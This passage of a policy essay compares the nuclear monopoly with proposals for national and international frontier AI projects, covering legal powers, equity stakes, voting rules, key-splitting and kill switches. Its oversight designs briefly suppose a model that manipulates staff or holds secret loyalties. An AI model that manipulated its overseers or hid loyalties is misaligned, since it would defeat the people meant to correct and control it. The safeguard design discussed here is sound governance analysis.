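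The order of the steps mattered much more. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, then the commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviets had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The order Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

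The Soviets also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed Soviet targets to American bombers, a problem that better drafting could not have solved.

In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin had committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and by the middle of the year both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

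Some international control followed in 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency began work with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The agency's record gives this some support, though three countries already had the bomb when it started work.

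### The Soviet programme and the end of the monopoly

Stalin also put the bomb under a single authority, headed by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria. The programme used prisoners as construction workers, and no voters, legislature or court could challenge it, as they could the American government. When a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957, the government hid the accident for about three decades. The Soviet Union also founded a second weapons laboratory, three years after Livermore opened, so both governments evidently saw value in having rival designers.

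The United States had tried to prolong its lead by buying up uranium through a trust it ran with its allies. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the trust controlled 97% of the world's output. He usually predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, but they tested one after four years, in August 1949. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to challenge Groves.

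The monopoly tempted some people to use it before it ended. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union first, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Truman did neither. The public was tired of war, and the United States was weaker than it looked, because it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many Soviet facilities were.

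The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, and no American leader used it to end democracy at home. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a bomb cannot run a government, arrest opponents or replace disobedient soldiers, and advanced AI might be able to do all of these. A project with a monopoly on such AI could also make as many copies as its chips could run, whereas the United States took years to build its first hundred bombs.

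### Where the nuclear analogy fails

**Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what is left.** If a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. The same check would not detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place.

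AI chips are a better match for uranium, since few companies make them and inspectors could count them. But the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. Counting chips would help inspectors find out who could train a frontier model, but they would need other evidence to know who was training one.

Only the government could lawfully buy an atomic bomb, so Congress could monopolise production without taking anything away from ordinary businesses. Around a billion people already use AI. Reserving all of it for the state would do enormous economic damage, and reserving only the strongest models would require a definition of "strongest" that kept up with the technology. Congress began to loosen the nuclear monopoly within eight years, before much of a commercial market existed, so the pressure to loosen an AI monopoly would probably be much greater.

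**The government already owned the technology.** In 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission could take over plants that the government had paid for. Private companies now lead AI, so a government would have to buy them at enormous cost, seize them or persuade their staff to move. It might still lose the best researchers, especially any who had joined a company because they did not want to work for the armed forces.

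Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons don't give a country much extra advantage once it has enough to retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point like this, so a lead could remain valuable for longer. In 2021 they also listed AI's openness as a difference, but AI is less open now that developers keep their strongest models private for months.

### What still applies to AI

Despite these differences, the lessons about people and institutions apply to AI better than the lessons about material do. Officials can hide a data centre's purpose from a legislature as easily as they hid a uranium plant's. An agency that wants its technology to succeed will struggle to judge the risks impartially, whether the technology is a reactor or a model. A single AI project would therefore probably need legislators with full access and a separate regulator from its first day, because the nuclear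 monopoly got both only after it had grown powerful.

The hope of controlling a technology through its raw materials applies much less well to AI. The United States had a 97% share of uranium output, yet its monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted less than five years, and nuclear material was easier to track than software. Chip controls might still delay a competitor usefully, but a plan for one project should not depend on them to keep everyone else out for decades.

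Zaidi and Dafoe think the international plan might have been easier to agree on if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, because each could then have given up about as much as the other. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb. The gap in AI is smaller, which offers some hope for an agreement. In 2026 the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, although China has far less computing power. If the United States merged its developers to pull further ahead, it would recreate the imbalance that made every first step towards agreement in 1946 look like a trap.

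## A single national project

A national project is a single frontier AI project controlled by one government. A government could create one without buying or seizing the private developers, by gaining a lot of control over them while leaving them legally separate. The number of developers might therefore fall to one in practice before anyone announced a merger.

### From contracts to ownership

The table lists six means of control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

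| Means | What the government gains | Developers left |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The influence of a large customer | Several |
| Licensing | The power to forbid training or release | Several, unless only one gets a licence |
| Equity stakes | A share of profits and perhaps votes | Several, unless the stakes give it control of them all |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue | Several |
| Taking over most computing power | A say in who can train large models | Probably one |
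| Outright nationalisation | Ownership and management | One, if it merges the companies |

The details can change which arrangement gives the government more power. A licence that an agency can withdraw at will gives it more than a 5% shareholding without votes. Developers can stay fairly independent if the agency must license everyone who meets published rules, but if it can refuse without giving a reason, they all have to please it.

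Nationalisation could still leave more than one developer. A government that bought two companies could keep them competing, as the United States did with its two nuclear weapons laboratories, but both would answer to the same owner.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that the Act's powers differ greatly in strength. The mildest is the power to demand information, which President Biden used to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests.

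Under a priority order, a company must serve the government before its other customers. The government uses these orders regularly, including for software. During a shortage of computing power, the company would have to process the Pentagon's queries first, but the Pentagon would get the same model as everyone else.

The Act also allows the president to make a company accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has rarely used that power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let it go.

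Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic could have tested this. The Pentagon could have argued that Claude without Anthropic's written limits was an existing product sold on new terms. Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because the Act does not clearly let a president make a company produce something new. The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare.

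The Act may also lapse. It was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. If Congress renews the Act, it could decide whether the Act covers frontier training.

### When several developers become one

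Several developers have effectively become one when nobody can train the next frontier model without a single authority's consent, even if the developers still have separate names, shareholders and products.

The US government could leave only one frontier AI project without a merger by taking over computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that frontier training outside its own project became impossible. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this, especially without Congress or the courts.

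For example, suppose the government had taken 80% of the computing power that the five best-resourced American developers used at the end of 2025. Its project would have had the equivalent of 4.9 million H100 chips. If four outside developers had shared the rest equally, each would have had the equivalent of about 306,000, a sixteenth of the project's total. Even if their computing power then grew fourfold a year, they would need two years to reach the project's starting point.

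A few large technology companies own most AI computing power, so the government could take much of what developers use by giving orders to those companies rather than to every developer.

Shareholdings would have a similar effect if they gave the government control of every developer's board. A small stake in each developer would not have this effect, but it would still give otherwise separate companies a common owner.

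### Why some people want a national project

The best-known forecast of a national project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the US government to start one by about 2027 or 2028, once officials understood what superintelligence could do. He thought the AI companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as defense contractors work with the Pentagon. The main researchers would move to a secure site.

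Aschenbrenner argued that a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not command something as powerful as a superintelligence. A government, he argued, at least has courts, elections and a military chain of command. He also argued that a secure lead would let a national project slow down when its models became most dangerous. This last argument assumes that the government would use its lead for caution, which the Manhattan Project did not do.

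The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a new Manhattan Project was less drastic than the name suggests. It asked Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for AI supplies to have the highest priority rating in defence purchasing. The US could do both and still have several competing developers.

Calls for public ownership in 2026 were more often about who would control AI and profit from it. In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna, who recounts their argument in *Who should own AI?* (2026), disagreed and thought the state should be a referee rather than the main player. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*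 (2026).

In October, the columnist Spencer Ackerman went further, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few oligarchs. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, Ackerman suggested in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) giving the owners $20 and bus fare. Ackerman also worried that the companies were becoming part of the security state. Nationalisation alone would make that problem worse, because the developers would then belong to the same government as the security agencies.

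### Objections to a national project

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He mainly argues that competition shows which ideas work. If the government owned developers, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and politics would influence their choices. He also fears for free speech, and thinks ordinary taxes and general regulation could deal with concerns about AI.

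This is a strong objection to taking shares to spread AI's profits, since a tax could raise the money without making the government an owner. It is a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner, because a tax would not prevent spying. People also disagree about whether slower innovation would be bad. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control might see it as the main attraction of a national project.

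In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, object that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes rivals would let the United States gain lasting dominance. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a threatened rival to attack the project instead, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. The project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. A private company close to dominance might provoke the same attacks, but a merger ordered by a president would make the country's intentions much harder to deny.

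Cost and law are also obstacles. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth nearly $1 trillion in 2026. A token payment would not survive a court challenge. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president would probably need a new law to nationalise AI, and legislators could use it to set conditions.

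### What the US government had done by late 2026

The Genesis Mission sounds most like a national project. President Trump created it in November 2025 by an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, then use them to build AI for research in fields such as energy and materials. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among the companies that agreed to work with the mission, but they kept their own models, owners and training plans, so it did not merge any developers. It could still give the government experience in running large AI systems, which would make a later national project easier to start.

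**Equity stakes** came closer to changing who controls the developers. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. Trump was still exploring the idea later that month (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

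A 5% stake would change the government's incentives, though it would not merge any projects. Suppose a safety order would cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by a tenth. The government would lose $5 billion with a 5% stake and $50 billion with the 50% stake Sanders wanted. The officials who wrote the order would not lose their own money, but the Treasury might ask them to reconsider.

Owning shares in every developer would also make the government care less which one won. If OpenAI gained $10 billion in value by taking business from Anthropic, and Anthropic lost $8 billion, an investor with 5% of OpenAI alone would gain $500 million, while an investor with 5% of both would gain only $100 million. A government with stakes in both might therefore want them to race less, and might be less pleased when one exposed the other's faults.

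The **Super Intelligence Force**, Trump's October 2026 task force, coordinates federal work on AI. According to the Associated Press, it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The task force does not train models, and Trump's announcement did not mention merging developers.

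The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as moving towards soft rather than total nationalisation, which seems right. None of these measures reduced the number of developers, but together they could make the US government a customer, overseer and part-owner of every American developer.

### Whether one project would be harder to rob

Protection against the theft of model weights is one of the better arguments for a national project. A thief facing six developers can choose the one with the weakest defences. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on each and closer help from the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights without government help.

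But merging developers does not necessarily reduce every security weakness. Forethought points out that some weaknesses grow with a project's total size, including its number of buildings and employees. Suppose, as an invented example, that six developers each let 500 people handle their model weights, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance a year of helping a thief. With 3,000 people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. If the developers merged and kept all 3,000, it would still be 26%. It would fall to 10% if the merged project needed only 1,000 people, but rise to 45% if it grew to 6,000.

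A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might also attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China.

The government could also protect several developers without merging them. It could vet their staff, warn them about foreign spies and make strict security a condition of training frontier models. Companies would have a strong reason to comply if refusing meant losing the right to compete. Guarding several projects would cost more than guarding one, and the agencies might not have enough specialists for six sites, but better security technology could reduce the cost.

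Much of a secret project's security would come from having no customers. OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres because people all over the world want to use them. A national project could keep its weights in one building with no internet connection, but then it could not sell its best model online. A private developer could protect an unreleased model in the same way.

### How a national project might work

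Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project safer if one happens, without arguing for or against it. The proposal would place the project under a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and certain uses of them inside the project.

The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that going ahead is safe, at four kinds of checkpoint:

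1. Before pre-training begins
2. After pre-training, before further training
3. Before staff use the model for their own research
4. Before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power

The work could continue only if well over half of the board agreed. If the team could not make a convincing case, the project would stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this is likely, because researchers do not yet know how to prove that a much more advanced model is safe.

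Anyone on the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A designated colleague who had no contact with the model would carry out the halt, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, which should limit sabotage. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

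Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to an expert panel anonymously, through a representative. For urgent warnings, the project could copy the system that US intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

With no domestic competitor, the project could more easily keep to its rules for stopping, though perhaps not if the president thought China was about to catch up.

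### Who could stop the project's leaders

Most of these safeguards would protect against a dangerous model, but people could still misuse a safe and obedient one. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration outside the proposal's scope and would exclude the board from strategic decisions, partly to prevent it from becoming too powerful. A model might therefore pass every safety check even if officials planned to use it against their political opponents.

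| Who might object | Power over unsafe training | Power over misuse of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Can halt it for a short time | Can refuse to help or tell someone |
| The board | Can forbid it | Can refuse some new uses, but only on safety grounds |
| An inspector general | Can investigate and report | Can investigate and report |
| The president | Can halt it | Can forbid it, unless the president is responsible |
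| Congress | Can cut funding or change the law | Can do the same, if it finds out |

The board would be stronger if the president could not fill it with allies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members much as the government does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. If major decisions needed four votes out of five, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree.

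That protection would disappear if the president could dismiss anyone who voted no. In 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. Congress could write limits on dismissal into the law, but courts might strike them down or take months to enforce them.

Congress could also have less control over the project's funding than it seems. A secret military project would need new funds from Congress every year, but a national project with a billion customers could pay for itself. Legislators would keep more control if the law required the project to send its earnings to the Treasury and request a budget like any other agency.

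They would also need to know what the project's models were doing. The law could require the project to record every important use of its strongest models and give a copy to inspectors who worked for Congress, not the president. The inspectors could then look for misuse without waiting for an employee to risk prison by revealing it.

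## A single international project

An international project is a single frontier AI project that several governments control jointly. A president who could dismiss the officials overseeing a national project could not dismiss a foreign government's representatives. Whether the foreign governments could stop an abuse would depend on who votes, where the data centres are and who can decrypt the models.

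Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan, in which a coalition of democracies would share control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States would consult its allies but make the decisions itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a worldwide project that could include China.

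### What Intelsat and CERN controlled

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications network. Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Its members owned the ground stations, private companies built the satellites under contract, and armed forces had separate systems.

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose a joint project partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

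CERN, the European physics organisation, controls laboratories and particle accelerators. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Each member state has one vote, and richer states pay more.

Belfield sees one useful parallel with CERN. Accelerators became too expensive for small countries to build alone, and frontier training may become too expensive for almost any company. But CERN's openness would not suit a technology with major military uses. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a closer match, because the United States led the programme and allies paid for different levels of access. The F-35 programme also ran late and over budget.

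### The designs compared

| | Forethought's coalition | Belfield's partnership | Finke's worldwide project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding democracies, with others free to buy in | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Countries that have agreed to limit AI training, perhaps including China |
| Decisions | Votes in proportion to shares, with stricter rules for major decisions | The United States decides after consulting the others | Left open |
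| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | In the United States | Left open |
| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | Held by the project, perhaps with copies at licensed organisations | Left open |
| Private developers | Work under contract | Join as partners or build smaller models | Remain under the training limit |
| Ending | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | Members can withdraw, and investment grows in stages | Left open |

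In Forethought's proposal, the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though TSMC makes most of the chips such a project would need, because Forethought hopes China might join. Belfield would include Taiwan.

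Forethought proposes that the project hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project's members would forbid anyone else to use more than 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold, to train a model without the project's approval. Other developers would also have to show that their models could not automate much AI research.

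Belfield would control chip sales instead of imposing a ban. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips first, or perhaps only, to the project, which could pass them on after training. Private developers could then adapt the project's models or train smaller ones. They would keep more of their current work if the project did only pre-training.

### Why several governments might restrain one another

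Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so quickly that the first project to reach AGI became stronger than every other organisation. Its managers would in effect run a world government, whether or not anyone had planned one. Forethought therefore wants more than one government to lead the project.

The paper gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy. First, each country would fear domination by the others, so it would demand safeguards before joining. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so if one member became authoritarian, the others would probably oppose it.

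Belfield describes a project that would have to tell its members when a training run was starting, how long it would take and how much computing power it would use. A president who wanted to use AI for a surprise attack would have to deceive the allies and companies or persuade them to help.

Suppose each of nine governments has an independent 10% chance of coming under a leader who would abuse the project. If abuse required the consent of six governments, the risk would be less than one in 10,000. But if an abusive host government had a 50% chance of seizing the project by force, the risk would be about 5%, however many allies had joined. The allies' main problem is therefore whether they can stop the host from seizing the project.

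### How much the allies' votes would count

Intelsat gave the allies limited but real power. Its founding treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 of 100 votes. The Americans could settle ordinary questions alone, but 14 kinds of major decision needed at least 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so these decisions also needed some European support.

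The European countries had negotiated as a bloc and could stop a major decision by voting together. The treaty limited this power for some urgent matters, including budgets and launches, by lowering the requirement to 8.5 votes after 60 days, so Canada, Australia and Japan could then end a deadlock.

Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules, whether or not they are members, and sell 23% to new members, including companies. The United States could decide most questions by itself, and nothing could pass without its vote.

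Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The founders' agreement matters more than it seems because companies could own shares but not vote. If the project counted only voting shares, the American share of the votes would depend on who else had bought shares.

| Who votes | US share of votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
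|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 78% | Yes |
| Founders and holders of the reserved 10% | 68% | Yes |
| Holders of all the shares | 52% | No |

Forethought's draft treaty contains the two-thirds rule but omits the condition about founders. Under the draft, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone, especially in the early years. If the condition were restored, the United States would need support from five other founders, and any four founders could block it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could block it together, but Britain, Germany and the Netherlands could not.

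Two other gaps favour the host. Enforcing the treaty would count as a major decision, so the United States could veto action against itself. It is unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside the project. If it doesn't, the United States could decide alone what the project did with a model that nobody outside it had seen.

### Switches and keys

Votes are of little use if the host country can ignore the result and send soldiers to the data centres. Forethought therefore suggests giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It also suggests encrypting the model weights so that unlocking them requires at least six of the nine founders.

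The project could use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a curve, to require several people to cooperate to decrypt the model's weights. In the simplest case, any two of three people can recover the number. If the secret is 7, the organiser might choose the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give the three people its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, which has a height of 7 at *x* = 0. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could have any height at *x* = 0. Requiring six of nine people takes a curve with more bends, and real systems use a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about the secret. It would be easiest to split the short key that decrypts the weights, rather than the weights themselves.

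Splitting the key would protect stored weights well, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If American data centres were running the model when the United States decided to take over the project, its government might not need anyone else's part of the key. Protecting a running model would also require chips that hide the weights from the people operating them.

Kill switches would help at that point, but a government might use its switch by mistake or for blackmail. If each of nine governments had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the project's annual chance of a needless shutdown would be 8.6%. Requiring two governments to act together would make this much less likely.

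Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, offers an alternative in a footnote in case the United States refuses such switches. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those if another member broke the agreement. The United States would probably find this easier to accept, but it would keep its own chips. An American takeover would be slower, perhaps by months, but might still succeed.

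### Why the United States might agree

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a plan whose central idea is to give other countries influence over only a few decisions. Under this plan, the United States would give up little day-to-day control and gain money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips.

Allies also have more to bargain with than they did over satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently do without, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. Belfield suggests allies could start a rival project, but doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection. Forethought admits many of these threats look unlikely now, but expects them to become more believable if governments conclude that AGI is close.

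The partners would need to settle any such bargain while the United States still needed something from them. Britain learned this when Congress cut it off from nuclear collaboration in 1946.

### Decisions that take too long

Intelsat is an encouraging example of how quickly governments can start a joint project. They signed its first agreement two years after the US Congress passed the law that led to it, and the first satellite launched eight months later. Negotiating in a small group and leaving the hardest questions for later both helped.

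Settling those questions then took four years, from the opening of talks in February 1969 until the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI models would gain 56 points in that time, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Belfield would avoid deadlock by leaving decisions to the United States, but this would also remove most of the allies' power to stop the United States. Forethought's compromise allows quick decisions on ordinary matters and slow ones on major matters. The slow process works well for disputes over releasing a model, because the model stays unreleased in the meantime, but badly for disputes over punishing a member, because the violation can continue.

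### A project stronger than its members

Intelsat could never have overpowered the countries that owned it. Its satellites were useless without ground stations, which its members owned and hosted on their territory. An AGI project would also depend on its members at first, for chips, electricity and staff. But if its AI could eventually design chips, run factories and defend data centres, the members could lose that leverage over the project.

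Finke raises a similar concern that a worldwide project could become powerful relative to any one member, which might make governments reluctant to create it. Finke rates the idea low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty.

CERN tries to keep its staff impartial by forbidding them to take instructions from any government. In an AGI project, such a rule would make it harder for the host country to give secret orders, but it could also make the managers harder to control. Forethought instead proposes building limits into the models to prevent loyalty to any one person or country. The member countries would then need to check the models for secret loyalties, which would be harder without another developer's AI to help.

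### How members leave and how the project ends

Intelsat let any country leave on three months' notice, provided it paid its share of existing commitments. A note in the United Nations treaty series records that the Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and left that December.

Belfield expects the threat of withdrawal to keep the United States reasonable. That threat would be strongest early on, when the project still needed an ally's money or equipment, and much weaker once the project had a powerful model. A departing ally could refuse to pay for the next data centre, but the existing models would still work.

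Forethought's split key could make departures more disruptive. If four of the nine founders left and kept their parts of the key, the remaining five could not unlock the stored weights. But the draft treaty has no rule for withdrawal, so it is unclear whether departing founders could keep their parts.

Forethought wants the first agreement to be temporary, because people may design better institutions once they understand AGI and can use it for advice. In the meantime, each country's voting weight would stay fixed, because if votes followed population, a country might gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

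Intelsat shows that a dominant country can keep a promise to renegotiate. Its permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink. If it expected its lead in AGI to grow, it would have much less reason to give up its majority. The draft treaty also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline.

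Finke considers an agreement among countries to cap the computing power used in training, with the creation of a worldwide project as one possible condition for raising the cap. If a particular country had to join the project, it could keep the cap in place by staying out. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

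### What the designs offer countries left out

A country left out of an international project would have much the same reasons to race, steal the weights or attack the data centres as a country facing an American national project. Bringing in allies might calm China somewhat, since a secret attack is harder to plan with eight other governments involved. But it might also alarm China more, because the project would unite most of the countries that make advanced chips.

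Forethought proposes that the project reward non-member countries that stay under the training limit and do not attack members. These countries could buy limited access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise to respect their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

Law-abiding outsiders would also receive some of the profits. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half by population. With about 190 countries sharing it, China would get just under 0.9% of the project, compared with 52% for the United States. China could also apply to join and buy a larger share.

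That may be a poor reward for giving up frontier AI. The promise about sovereignty would be worth more, but it would be hard to enforce against a project with superintelligence. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which asked it to accept a similar imbalance.

Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of spying, and would keep limiting its access to advanced chips. In return, the partnership could offer inspections and share edited versions of its risk assessments. This might reassure China that no attack was imminent, but China would still be permanently behind.

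A worldwide project would include China, but the other members would suspect its government of spying, and the project would require cooperation that Finke calls perhaps unprecedented.

Forethought also defends limiting votes to democracies by arguing that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people would matter far more than then extending the vote to all 8 billion. This is a strong argument against dictatorship, but the people left out might reasonably feel that it does little for them. Forethought calls its choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible one.

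### From four projects to one

Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a national one, and ranks it best on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are personal judgements, and the private option is a single project, so they do not show that the partnership would be safer than several private developers.

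Belfield concedes that the plan would concentrate power, moving "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and could reduce innovation. Belfield argues that rising costs had already limited frontier training to a handful of very large companies and their partners. But four companies can still expose one another's misconduct. Belfield accepts that a single project would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

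Forethought, also unsure, tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries that it would be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. In the newsletter version, the author reports having become "more hesitant" since first writing it. The author now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems follow their makers' intentions. If both are true, a merger would prevent less harm, and the loss of independent developers would be harder to justify.

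## How separate developers can act as one without merging

Developers could get some of a merger's safety benefits by agreeing to slow down while remaining separate companies. A few legally separate developers that act together on pace, access or terms are a coordinated oligopoly. Each could still expose the others' misconduct, a check that a merger into a single project would remove. But companies that can keep an agreement to slow down may also be able to keep agreements that harm everyone else.

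### Why rivals keep an agreement that no court enforces

Economists study such agreements with a repeated pricing game. Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the firms charge the price a monopolist would charge, each earns an equal share of the monopoly profit *M*, or *M*/*N*, in every period. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes all the customers and earns *M* for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

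Whether cheating pays depends on how much the firms care about the future. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next period. Keeping the agreement is worth *M*/*N* + δ*M*/*N* + δ²*M*/*N* + …, which adds up to (*M*/*N*)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *M*. The firms therefore keep the agreement if:

(M/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

For example, three firms sharing $300 million earn $100 million each. A firm that cheats gains an extra $200 million now and loses $100 million in every later period. At δ = 2/3, those losses are worth $200 million today, so the firm neither gains nor loses by cheating.

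With more firms, each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others, so they must be more patient to keep the agreement. Poor monitoring also means they must be more patient. If the others need *k* periods to notice a price cut, the cheat collects *M* in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

| Firms | Lowest δ if rivals notice after one period | Lowest δ if rivals notice after three |
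|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

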